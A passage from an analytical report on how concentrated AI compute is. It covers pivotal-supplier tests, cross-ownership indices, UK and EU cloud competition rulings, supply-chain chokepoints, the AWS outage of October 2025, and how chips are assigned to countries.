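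Suppose total capacity is 20 units and the largest provider holds 5, leaving 15 with the others. With units in millions of H100-equivalents, this is roughly Google's position among owners of AI chips at the end of 2025. If demand is 18, the index is 15/18 = 0.83 and the provider is pivotal. If demand is 14, the index is 15/14 = 1.07 and the provider is not pivotal. The HHI is the same in both cases because holdings have not changed.

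The formula can be rearranged into a simpler test, in which a provider is pivotal if its share of capacity is larger than the share that is idle. At a demand of 18, a tenth of the capacity is idle, so any provider with more than 10% is pivotal. On the ownership figures for the end of 2025, that would include Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as well as Google. If only 3% were idle, CoreWeave would also be pivotal, with its 4%. When all capacity is in use, every provider is pivotal, however small, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

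Providers can also be pivotal together. When demand is 14 units, no single provider is pivotal, but if the two largest hold 5 and 3.5 units, the others have only 11.5 units, or 0.82 of demand (own calculation). PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, tests for this with three suppliers at a time.

Applying the test to compute requires removing captive use from both capacity and demand. If half of the largest provider's 5 units serve its own products, it would keep using them that way even if it stopped selling to others. The other providers would then have 15 units to meet a demand of 15.5 instead of 18, which gives an index of 0.97 (own calculation). The largest provider is still pivotal, but the shortage it could cause shrinks from 3 units to 0.5.

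Demand for compute also depends much more on price than demand for electricity does, because a developer can postpone a training run, use a smaller model or make users wait. An analyst would have to estimate how much customers want at today's price, including those turned away by providers, who don't appear in sales figures.

### Is compute scarce now?

Evidence of scarcity has changed several times since 2023. That year, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the power of large technology companies, pointed to delays at the major cloud companies and to reports that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware. It argued that scarcity gave the few companies that controlled compute significant market power. The shortage then eased. According to Copenhagen Economics, rental prices for chips often used in AI fell from a peak of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024.

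Prices in 2026 suggest that compute has become scarce again. Google's deal with SpaceX, at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, costs over twice the 2024 price. A single contract doesn't establish the market price, and this one may include services that an hourly rental doesn't. Still, a company with millions of chips probably wouldn't pay so much if it had plenty of suitable capacity idle.

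If compute is that scarce, some providers are probably pivotal even though the ownership index is only about 1,300. Identifying them would require data on spare capacity and unmet demand. Average electricity use is a poor substitute because a chip can be idle for an hour while still under contract.

### Stakes in rivals

The ordinary HHI treats every provider as independent. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified index (MHHI) for markets in which firms, or their shareholders, own parts of rivals. Suppose the managers of firm *j* value each dollar of firm *k*'s profit at *w*ⱼₖ dollars of their own firm's. Adding those profits to Cournot's model gives

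$$\text{MHHI} = \text{HHI} + \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_{jk}\, s_j s_k$$

with shares in percent. The weights depend on who receives each firm's profits and who controls its decisions:

$$w_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}$$

Here β*ᵢₖ* is the fraction of firm *k*'s profits that owner *i* receives, and γ*ᵢⱼ* is owner *i*'s degree of control over firm *j*.

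If the 40% provider buys a quarter of the 20% provider, the effect depends greatly on whether it also gains control.

| What the 40% provider buys (own calculations) | Points added | MHHI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the profits, with no control | 0.25 × 40 × 20 = 200 | 3,200 |
| The whole company | 2 × 40 × 20 = 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 25% of the profits, with full control | (0.25 + 4) × 40 × 20 = 3,400 | 6,400 |

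In the last row, buying a quarter of a company raises the index more than buying all of it, because a buyer with full control but only a quarter of the profits has more reason to sacrifice the smaller company's sales to raise its own. It keeps all of its own gain and bears only a quarter of the smaller company's loss. In practice, company law and other shareholders usually limit such behaviour.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu used the modified index to argue that large investment funds with stakes in several American airlines had raised ticket prices by 3 to 7%. O'Brien and other economists re-examined the question and found no such effect. Like the HHI, the modified index uses market shares, which depend on the same costs and demand as prices do, so a correlation between the index and prices is hard to interpret.

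Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers would barely change an index of compute sellers. Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held roughly 27% of OpenAI, but if OpenAI sells no compute, its market share is zero and the stake adds nothing to the index. Such stakes would have a small effect on an index of compute users. Google's stake in Anthropic was reportedly 14% in early 2025, without voting rights. With Google DeepMind's share of running compute at 10% and Anthropic's at 7%, a stake of that size would add 0.14 × 10 × 7, or about 10 points, while a full merger would add 140 (own calculations).

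The larger concern is that these stakes link suppliers to their customers, a relationship the modified index was not designed to measure. A cloud company that owns part of one developer might give it chips that a rival developer also needs. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies certain consultation, control or exclusivity rights, and required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to compute and make it harder for the developers to change supplier. Market shares would not reveal these risks, so a study of them has to examine the contracts.

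### The dispute over competition in compute

Researchers and authorities disagree about whether compute is competitive, partly because they study different markets. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), raises many of the same concerns as AI Now. The table compares these two positions with those of Copenhagen Economics and the three authorities.

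| Source | Market studied | Main evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | Chip design, chip manufacturing and cloud | Shortages in 2023 | Scarcity gives the holders of compute market power |
| Corrigan | The AI industry, mainly American | Industry structure and economic research | Large companies can use compute to hold back rivals |
| Copenhagen Economics, for AWS | Compute for generative AI | Entry, growth and prices up to mid-2025 | Competition is increasing |
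| CMA | Cloud services in the UK and EEA | Shares, profits and switching | Competition is not working well |
| FTC staff | Three partnerships between cloud companies and developers | Contracts and company documents | Possible risks to access and switching |
| European Commission | Cloud services in the EU | Size, lock-in and a long-held lead | Amazon and Microsoft are gatekeepers |

Corrigan is mainly concerned about innovation. He argues that incumbents can "pick winners and losers" by controlling computing infrastructure, and recommends more competition between compute providers. He illustrates the danger with AT&T, whose telephone monopoly helped pay for research at Bell Labs. The company invented an answering machine but held it back for fear of harming its own business. A measure of margins wouldn't detect that kind of harm. Corrigan acknowledges that too much competition can reduce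 innovation, because firms with thin profits have less to spend on research.

Copenhagen Economics' count of more than 100 providers is useful evidence that companies can enter the market, but most entrants may be tiny. Copenhagen Economics also cites an estimate that the three largest cloud companies had about 75% of the public cloud but nearly 96% of its new AI projects. It reports that several newer providers, including CoreWeave, more than doubled their revenue in a year. But CoreWeave's main customer is almost certainly Microsoft, so part of CoreWeave's growth added to the capacity of a company it supposedly competes with.

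The evidence on prices is also ambiguous. Copenhagen Economics reports that the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of processing speed has fallen by about 74% since 2019. Better chips cut costs, which would lower prices even without competition. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on half of any cost reduction. Showing that competition caused the fall would require comparing prices with costs.

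Copenhagen Economics cites a Google Cloud survey in which 93% of AI developers and users relied on several sources of compute, while the CMA found that using several clouds was uncommon among small and medium-sized customers. These findings are compatible because the survey covered AI work and counted companies that combined one cloud with their own machines, whereas the CMA looked at cloud customers in general.

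### What the British and European authorities decided

In July 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had each held "significant unilateral market power", citing high concentration and barriers to entry. Its case doesn't depend on an HHI. It also found that both companies had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years, which is more direct evidence of market power than market shares are. Very efficient companies can earn high returns too, but the CMA found that customers faced serious obstacles to leaving.

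Some of Microsoft's market power came from its software, which no measure of compute would capture. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its programs than it charged some of its own cloud customers. Large providers also commonly offer discounts to customers who commit to a certain level of spending, but the CMA concluded that these did not harm competition because rivals could profitably compete against them.

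The inquiry recommended investigations that could have given both companies "strategic market status" in cloud services, which lets the CMA set rules for a company's conduct. In March 2026 the CMA chose not to prioritise them and accepted voluntary commitments instead, which the technology industry association CCIA (2026) welcomed. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped their fees for moving data to another provider and connected their data centres directly to those of rivals, starting with Google. The CMA wants further changes, including easier management of logins across clouds. It has not ruled out a full investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), and plans another update in spring 2027.

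On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to fall under it. The companies have six months to comply with the duties, which include letting customers move their data continuously and in real time. Kirkwood reports that violations can bring fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

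Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service met the law's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sell to businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The European Commission could still designate the two services after an investigation. Its preliminary findings cited their large, entrenched customer bases, high switching costs and AI tools (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). A separate investigation into whether the law's duties suit cloud services is still open, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

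An index of compute ownership would have ranked Google first, but the CMA and the Commission both focused on Amazon and Microsoft. Those two companies have more cloud customers than Google, and the authorities believed those customers find it hard to leave.

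## What a provider index misses: shared suppliers, outages and oversight

Suppose ten cloud companies each hold a tenth of the world's AI compute, and one factory packages the chips for all ten. The HHI is 1,000 and the effective number of providers is 10, so none looks dominant. But if a fire closes the factory, none of them can add capacity until it reopens.

The HHI would be 1,000 before the fire, during the closure and afterwards, because a stoppage that hits every provider equally leaves their shares unchanged. The HHI would also be 1,000 if each of the ten companies had its own factory.

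Existing chips would keep running after the fire, so the compute shortfall would build up over time. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month closure would leave the companies with 45% less compute than planned, and a year's closure with 70% less (own calculations: 1 − 1/√3.3 and 1 − 1/3.3).

### Akimitsu's index for each layer

One remedy is to calculate a separate index for each step of the supply chain, as Akimitsu did using shares from published sources. When a source reports small holders only as a group, their combined share counts towards the total but adds nothing to the index, so every result is a lower bound.

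Each figure also has one of four confidence tiers. "Measured" figures come from a primary count or official statistics, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured parts. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions, and "proxy" figures stand in for something Akimitsu could not observe directly. The data and code are public.

| Layer | Holders | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
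| Use of the most advanced AI models | Firms | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Firms | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | Firms | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firms | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Firms | 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Firms | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Copper mining | Countries | 23% | 1,206 |
| Cobalt refining | Countries | 79% | 6,241 |
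| Rare-earth processing | Countries | 90% | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | Countries | 93% | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | Countries | 99% | 9,804 |

The figures for packaging, cobalt, rare earths and graphite are exactly the square of the leading share, so they add no information to it. The memory index of 4,174 also reflects the smaller suppliers' shares. With three suppliers and a leader at 57%, it implies that the other two hold about 22% and 21% (own calculation).

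Some important steps have no index because Akimitsu found only the leading firm's share. One firm supplies about 86% of AI chips, which would put the index at 7,396 or more (own calculation). But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplied about 66% of the computing capacity sold by late 2025, which would lower that minimum to 4,356.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises from the models and cloud platforms towards the physical inputs. The rise is uneven, since copper mining scores lower than the cloud and no layer scores higher than lithography. Still, an index of providers leaves out the most concentrated parts of the chain.

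Concentration in these inputs threatens supply more than price. If an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost *C*, and its price is *p*, then

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p} = \theta$$

If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in the price of gallium would add only 0.01% to the cost of the chip (own calculation). But a factory that needs gallium for its chips would have to stop making them if it couldn't get any. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

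Akimitsu also calculated the index for mineral reserves to see whether geology explains the concentration. For graphite, the index is 1,833 for reserves, 6,114 for mining and 8,649 for processing. China has 32% of the reserves but does 93% of the processing. Other countries could therefore build processing plants, but that takes years, and an established producer can cut its prices to drive newcomers out.

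### How far the layers are comparable

The cloud figure is a proxy because it uses shares of revenue rather than of installed compute. It happens to be close to the ownership index of 1,260 to 1,350 for the end of 2025, although Amazon leads by revenue and Google by compute.

Defining the cloud market broadly lowers its index, which is already below packaging's, and so widens the gap between the two layers. Akimitsu is therefore wrong to say that the broad definition makes the contrast between layers look smaller than it is.

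The rule for small holders also widens the gap. Small holders have 10% of the packaging market and could add at most 100 points. In the cloud they have 37% and could add about 470 points, even if none of them is larger than Google, which has 14% (own calculations).

Mixing firms and countries is a bigger problem. The three largest cloud companies are all American, so an index of the cloud by country would be at least 63², or 3,969 (own calculation). In Akimitsu's figures for AI models, the index by developer was around 490 in 2025, while the index by country reached 5,539 in the first part of 2026. A fair comparison with gallium or graphite would measure everything by country.

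The comparison also assumes that each layer is a separate market with few or no substitutes. For packaging, Akimitsu uses TSMC's share of CoWoS, which is TSMC's own process, so a market defined around it is bound to look concentrated. The figure of 8,100 overstates the dependence of a chip designer who could switch to a rival process, such as Intel's. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that even in lithography, some experts think other machines could make high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

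Even allowing for these objections, packaging and the cloud differ in concentration when both are measured by firm. But the indices are too uneven for small differences to mean much, and they don't show how long a buyer would need to find another supplier.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A failure at a shared supplier can also stop compute that is already installed. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) describes as its most popular, disrupted services for more than 14 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites and apps went down.

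The fault began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it by looking up its name in the Domain Name System, the internet's address directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how the address disappeared. One program writes plans for the address records, and three copies of a second program, in separate zones, apply them. One copy fell far behind. Another applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones, just as the slow copy overwrote the new plan with its outdated one. The faster copy then deleted the outdated plan, which was now in use, and left the database with no address.

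The three copies were meant to let the system survive the failure of one. Two of them interfered with each other and caused the outage, a risk that a count of spare copies would not have revealed.

Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy throughout, but customers couldn't start new ones because the system that manages the physical machines needed the database to track them. When the database came back, so many machines had to register again that the backlog overwhelmed the system, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Launches returned to normal about eight hours after the database did.

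During that time customers received "insufficient capacity" errors, although the machines were still there. A capacity index would have shown no change.

The effects also reached other regions, where some customers couldn't sign in to AWS's management console. For a time, customers of the data-analysis service Redshift in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because the software checked those logins through Northern Virginia. But customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

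Amazon's share of compute was therefore a poor predictor of what would fail. A customer with a long job already running would have lost less than that share suggested, while one whose machines were elsewhere but whose logins went through Virginia would have lost more.

Outages in 2026 had other shared causes. On 12 November, a hidden defect in Windows disrupted Microsoft's email, Teams and many other services. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect made servers unresponsive when planned maintenance, redirected Teams traffic and peak North American use coincided. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) also describes drone strikes in March on AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and an underground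 cable fault in October that cut power to one of Google's three London zones.

A software defect can spread to every machine that runs the same code, wherever it is. Drone strikes threaten every data centre in range, so two providers in the same city share a risk even though the HHI counts them separately. Most of these incidents hit ordinary cloud services, but AI clusters also need power, networks and login systems.

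### Failures that happen together

The HHI does have a precise meaning for outages, but only if providers fail independently. Suppose each provider's whole fleet is down with probability *p* at any given moment. On average, a fraction *p* of the world's compute is then down, however concentrated it is. Concentration affects how widely the loss varies around that average. If *L* is the share of compute that is down, *h* is the HHI divided by 10,000, and ρ is the correlation between any two providers' failures, then

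$$\text{Var}(L) = p(1-p)\left[h + \rho(1-h)\right]$$

With no correlation, the variance is proportional to the HHI. A provider index leaves out the second term in the brackets. The table applies the formula to the ten equal companies, assuming each is down 1% of the time.

| Correlation between failures (own calculations) | Average loss | Standard deviation of loss | HHI that would give the same spread with independent failures |
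|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 5.7% | 3,250 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7.4% | 5,500 |
| 1 | 1% | 9.9% | 10,000 |

With perfect correlation, ten companies are no safer than one. Adding providers helps less than the HHI suggests. Going from 10 to 20 equally sized companies halves the HHI, but at a correlation of 0.25 it lowers the figure in the last column only from 3,250 to 2,875 (own calculation).

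Nobody can estimate these correlations well from past outages, because the worst ones are rare and software changes constantly. A more practical approach is to list the shared components and ask what would stop if each one failed. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the fraction of provider *i*'s capacity that becomes unusable if component *j* fails. The share of all capacity that depends on the component is

$$D_j = \sum_i s_i\, a_{ij}$$

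The value of *a* depends on the task and on how much time has passed. In the AWS outage, it was close to zero for servers already running, but for several hours it was close to one for new servers in the region. The table gives invented values for the ten equal companies.

| What fails | Companies affected | Capacity each one loses | Share of all capacity lost (own calculations) |
|---|---|---|---|
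| The packaging factory, on the first day | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| The packaging factory, after a year | 10 | 70% of what it had planned to have | 70% |
| Login software that four companies share | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| The power line to one company's largest site | 1 | 30% | 3% |

These percentages can't go into an HHI, because they are not shares of one total. A chip needs memory, packaging and electricity, so 100% of capacity can depend on each. The best summary is probably the list itself, with the largest dependence first and an estimate of how long each replacement would take. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who studied natural disasters and found that customers suffered most when the input they lost was specific and hard to replace.

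Data on shared suppliers will be harder to find than data on chips. Providers rarely publish what their systems depend on, and they may not know themselves until something breaks. Cen and colleagues' map of links between AI companies could help identify shared suppliers, but a link doesn't show how much capacity would stop if the supplier failed.

### Concentration as an aid to oversight

A regulator may find concentration useful, even though the points above seem to favour having more factories, software suppliers and providers. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can oversee AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms, which people can copy and share. Large clusters are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and suppliers can refuse to provide them. Concentrated supply strengthens all three advantages because a government has fewer companies to deal with.

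Proposals from Heim, Anderljung and colleagues include an international registry of AI chips and a duty on cloud companies to report very large training runs. Cloud companies could also require customers to submit safety audit results before renting them large amounts of compute. The group wants regulators, rather than cloud companies, to set such conditions, because cloud companies earn money by granting access. The co-authors disagree about which ideas are desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the work, says that readers are right to be suspicious of possible bias.

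Based on ownership figures for the end of 2025, a reporting rule for five companies would cover 71% of the world's AI compute. If a hundred companies held equal shares, the rule would have to apply to 71 of them to cover the same amount (own calculation). A concentration ratio is more useful than the HHI for measuring a rule's coverage because it gives the share covered directly. The remaining 29% still matters, since anyone who wants to avoid oversight has a reason to rent from a company the rule doesn't cover.

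However, oversight doesn't necessarily require concentrated providers. Much of the argument that concentration makes oversight easier concerns chipmakers and their suppliers. In the opening example, a government with authority over the packaging factory could register every new chip, even though ten companies own them. That authority wouldn't extend to chips already sold, and strict limits would encourage buyers to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

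The opposing argument is that whoever controls so much compute has too much power over everyone else. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the means and motive to gain political power, which it can use to protect its position. Sastry and colleagues did not think in 2024 that compute providers were using their position for political ends, but said they might in future, and compared that power to social media companies' control over speech. Heim and colleagues warn that regulators and governments could abuse central control too.

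Some forms of oversight would also create shared points of failure. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renews their digital licence. They warn that an attacker could exploit this mechanism to disable computing infrastructure. An ordinary fault in the licensing system might do the same. If all ten companies used such chips, 100% of their capacity would depend on the licensing system, but the HHI would still be 1,000.

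With an HHI of 5,000, a regulator has only about two large companies to inspect, but the public also depends on those companies' decisions. The index doesn't show which matters more, because that depends on whether the greater danger comes from the providers or from their customers, and on how far the public can trust the regulator.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, would put compute alongside other sources of power. It covers technology companies, governments, universities, and civil society, which includes the general public. It defines power as a relationship in which one actor's wishes affect what another does, so it describes each pair of groups separately. Most of its components come from the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 analysis of power.

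| Component | Meaning | Invented example: a cloud company's power over a university |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources the first actor can use | AI chips |
| Means | How it uses them | Rationing access |
| Scope | Which of the other actor's choices it can affect | The size of the models the university trains |
| Degree | How much it changes the likelihood of each choice | The university becomes far more likely to drop a project |
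| Cost to the first actor | What using the power costs it | Lost rental income |
| Cost to the second actor | What complying or refusing costs it | Moving to another provider |

Compute is only one of the bases, along with money, data, expertise and models. Four groups form 12 one-way relationships, so a full set of scores would have 72 entries (own calculation). The proposal provides the framework but no scores. It recommends that experts from all four groups choose the indicators through the Delphi method. In this method, the experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round, until the answers stop changing.

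The proposal sets no formula for combining the entries. It allows for an overall profile of each actor but warns that the components may not be comparable, and it rejects a single number for an actor's total power. That caution is justified because the weights could decide which actor ranks higher. Suppose a company scores 90 for compute and 30 for legal authority, and a government scores 20 and 80. With equal weights, the company leads by 60 to 50. If legal authority counts twice as much as compute, the government leads by 60 to 50 (own calculation).

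The broader index would capture things that the HHI leaves out, such as a government's ability to order a company to switch off its chips even if the government owns none. Its measure of what the second actor would lose is especially useful, because it could show how hard it would be for a developer to leave its provider. But the proposal describes this in one place as the loss from complying and in another as the loss from refusing. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about dependence, since an actor that would lose little by refusing is not very dependent, however much it would lose by complying.

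This breadth would make the results depend heavily on expert judgement. Unlike an HHI, which any analyst can reproduce from the same list of fleets, a score for a company's political influence could differ greatly between expert panels. Such a measure could also count the same advantage twice, since money lets a company buy compute, which then earns it more money.

Treating technology companies as a single group would also hide how compute is divided among them. If one company bought all its rivals' chips, the sector's total compute would stay the same, while an HHI of providers would rise to 10,000. The proposal allows for splitting the sector into separate companies, but ten companies plus the other three groups would mean scoring 156 relationships with six entries each, or 936 entries in total (own calculation: 13 × 12 × 6).

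## Comparing countries and legal jurisdictions

A government that asks how concentrated compute is may want to know how the world's compute is divided among countries, or how the compute inside its own borders is divided among providers. The HHI can measure both, but one can infer almost nothing about either from a high value for the other.

A country whose only AI data centre has 0.1% of the world's compute has a provider index of 10,000, but it adds only 0.1² = 0.01 points to an index of world compute by country. Ranking countries by provider index would put it at the top, beside others with hardly any compute, so tables of national indices should also list each country's total compute.

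### Where chips stand, who owns them and whose law applies

To compare countries, an analyst needs a rule that assigns each chip to one of them. Suppose an American company designs a batch of chips, a Singaporean company buys them, and they run in a data centre in Malaysia. A rule based on location assigns the chips to Malaysia, and one based on ownership assigns them to Singapore. A rule based on legal jurisdiction could assign them to all three countries, since Malaysian law covers the building, Singaporean law covers the owner, and American export controls restrict where chips of American design may go. None of these rules assigns the chips to China, even if a Chinese developer rents the whole batch.

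*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under international law, the territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The United States and China have both used the nationality principle to make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. Several governments can therefore have a claim on one data centre. Whether a claim becomes control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states.

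Comparisons between countries can reverse depending on whether positions are counted by company headquarters or by place of production. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which countries have a position in each. Switzerland has nine positions and Vietnam has one when counted by headquarters, but Switzerland has one and Vietnam has four when counted by place of production. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production in a country is enough to establish government control.

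Legal reach matters for surveillance as well as for the power to switch machines off. Akimitsu cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state with jurisdiction over the central points of a global network can monitor what passes through them and deny its adversaries access.

But legal reach doesn't fit into an HHI, because the chips in Malaysia would count three times. An analyst can avoid this by publishing each country's reach as a separate percentage, or by counting only one legal tie per chip, such as the home country of the chip's designer.

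### A census of cloud regions

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), applied three similar rules to the public cloud, meaning compute that anyone can rent. They asked how much AI compute each country has on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip sellers come from.

The sample was nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market (Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe). The unit was the cloud region, a cluster of large data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes such a count, in which researchers go through the providers' websites and customer interfaces and record which types of AI chip a customer can rent in each region.

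According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Hawkins and colleagues found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, offered AI chips. In 24 of those countries the chips were suitable for training, and in the other nine only for inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in the public cloud, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27.

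Those counts imply an HHI by country between 800 and 1,320, assuming no other country had more regions than China (own calculation). That is as concentrated as 8 to 12 countries with equal shares, which seems surprisingly even. If the EU counted as one country, it would have more regions than the United States.

The result looks so even because a region counts once whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that developed a version of the method with Oxford researchers, calls this its main limitation. According to the OECD, software now queries the providers' systems, counts smaller units called availability zones, and sorts chips into four tiers. But each zone takes the tier of the best chip it offers, so a zone with a few H100s gets the same tier as one with thousands. The counts are therefore useful for finding countries that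 have no AI chips to rent, but they can't show how much compute the others have.

On the second question, about owners, Hawkins and colleagues give a country the highest level of sovereignty if a domestic company operates data centres on the country's own territory. Only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" reached that level. No other country could have, because all nine companies in the sample come from those places. A Japanese or Indian cloud company could serve its whole home market and still be missing from the sample. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may matter.

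On the third question, most of the chips came from Nvidia, so a country can have domestic data centres under domestic owners and still depend on an American supplier. Hawkins and colleagues don't treat any of the three levels as the correct one. For example, attracting foreign data centres makes a country's supply of compute more secure but also uses its electricity, water and land.

### Foreign operators

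Richardson and colleagues measured how often the territorial and nationality principles point to different countries. In 2024 they searched for data centre projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 planned or working projects in 123 of them, with a total value of $360 billion. For each project, they looked for the nationality of the operator, meaning the company that ran the site or sold cloud services from it.

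| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | negligible |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies operated less than a fifth of the projects, but these accounted for almost half of the investment because their average value was about four times that of the other projects (own calculation). Among projects that sources described as having AI uses, those operated by American companies accounted for 56% of the investment.

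The 48% is closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. Leaving out the projects with no identified operator would raise it to 75%, and counting them all as American would raise it to 84% (own calculations). Other problems could push it either way. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for compute, but building costs differ between countries. They found few Chinese projects because China publishes little about them. They also searched specifically for "sovereign compute projects", so they probably missed ordinary commercial sites, many of which American companies run.

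Even so, the figure gives a rough idea of how far American law extends. If 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States and American companies operate 48% of the rest, the American government has a legal claim on about 85% (own calculation: 72 + 0.48 × 28). Other governments keep their territorial claims on the 13% that American companies operate abroad, so the countries' percentages would add up to more than 100.

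### An index of where chips arrive

The 72% American share comes from Epoch AI's data on chip imports, which estimate where the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone. China received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. The American share contributes 72² = 5,184 points to the location index, and the Chinese share adds 100. The other 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it, and at most 164 points if no country exceeds China (one country at 10% and another at 8%). The index is therefore between 5,280 and 5,450, equivalent to 1.8 or 1.9 countries with equal shares (own calculations).

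Uncertainty about small countries' shares hardly affects the index. An error in the American share has a much larger effect, since lowering it from 72% to 71% would reduce the index by 143 points.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the data as a combination of customs records and domestic production figures. A country's new compute is what it imports plus what it makes, minus what it exports, but customs records make each amount harder to measure than it sounds. AEI, an American think tank, points out that the United States records imported chips inside phones and computers as phones and computers. This helps explain why the country recorded less than $1 billion of chip imports in 2023 from South Korea, one of the world's largest chip producers. AI chips often travel inside servers, so an analyst has to include the trade in servers and estimate how much of it is AI hardware.

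Importing and exporting countries may also record different values for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would assign more than $3 billion of servers to the wrong country.

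Bogaart and colleagues write that the compute "landed" in the United States or China, which is accurate wording because chips may since have moved to another country, legally or not. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. If the import data had placed all those chips in smaller importing countries, correcting the mistake would raise China's share by about 3 percentage points but the location index by less than 80 (own calculation, from a world stock of 20 million).

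There is little direct evidence of where compute is located. Liang reported in August 2026 that Epoch AI's survey of large sites placed three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in China. That is about 5% of the sites, half of China's share of arrivals, but it doesn't contradict the trade data. The Federal Reserve (2026), which has used Epoch AI's records of AI clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Location verification, a set of methods for checking where a chip physically is, may provide better evidence. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in it. They want to catch smugglers, but the results would also show where compute is now instead of where it first arrived.

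The concentration is even higher under the other assignment rules. At the end of 2025, eight American companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla) owned 78.5% of the world's AI compute. Assigning compute to the designer's home country requires a rougher estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia still supplies about 66% of the total, Huawei supplies less than 3%. If other Chinese designers supply the same amount as Huawei, American designers account for about 95%.

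| Rule for assigning chips (own calculations) | American share | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips arrived, since 2022 | 72% | 5,280 to 5,450 |
| Where the controlling company is based, end of 2025 | at least 78.5% | at least 6,160 |
| Where the designer is based, recent sales | about 95% | about 9,000 |

### From countries to companies

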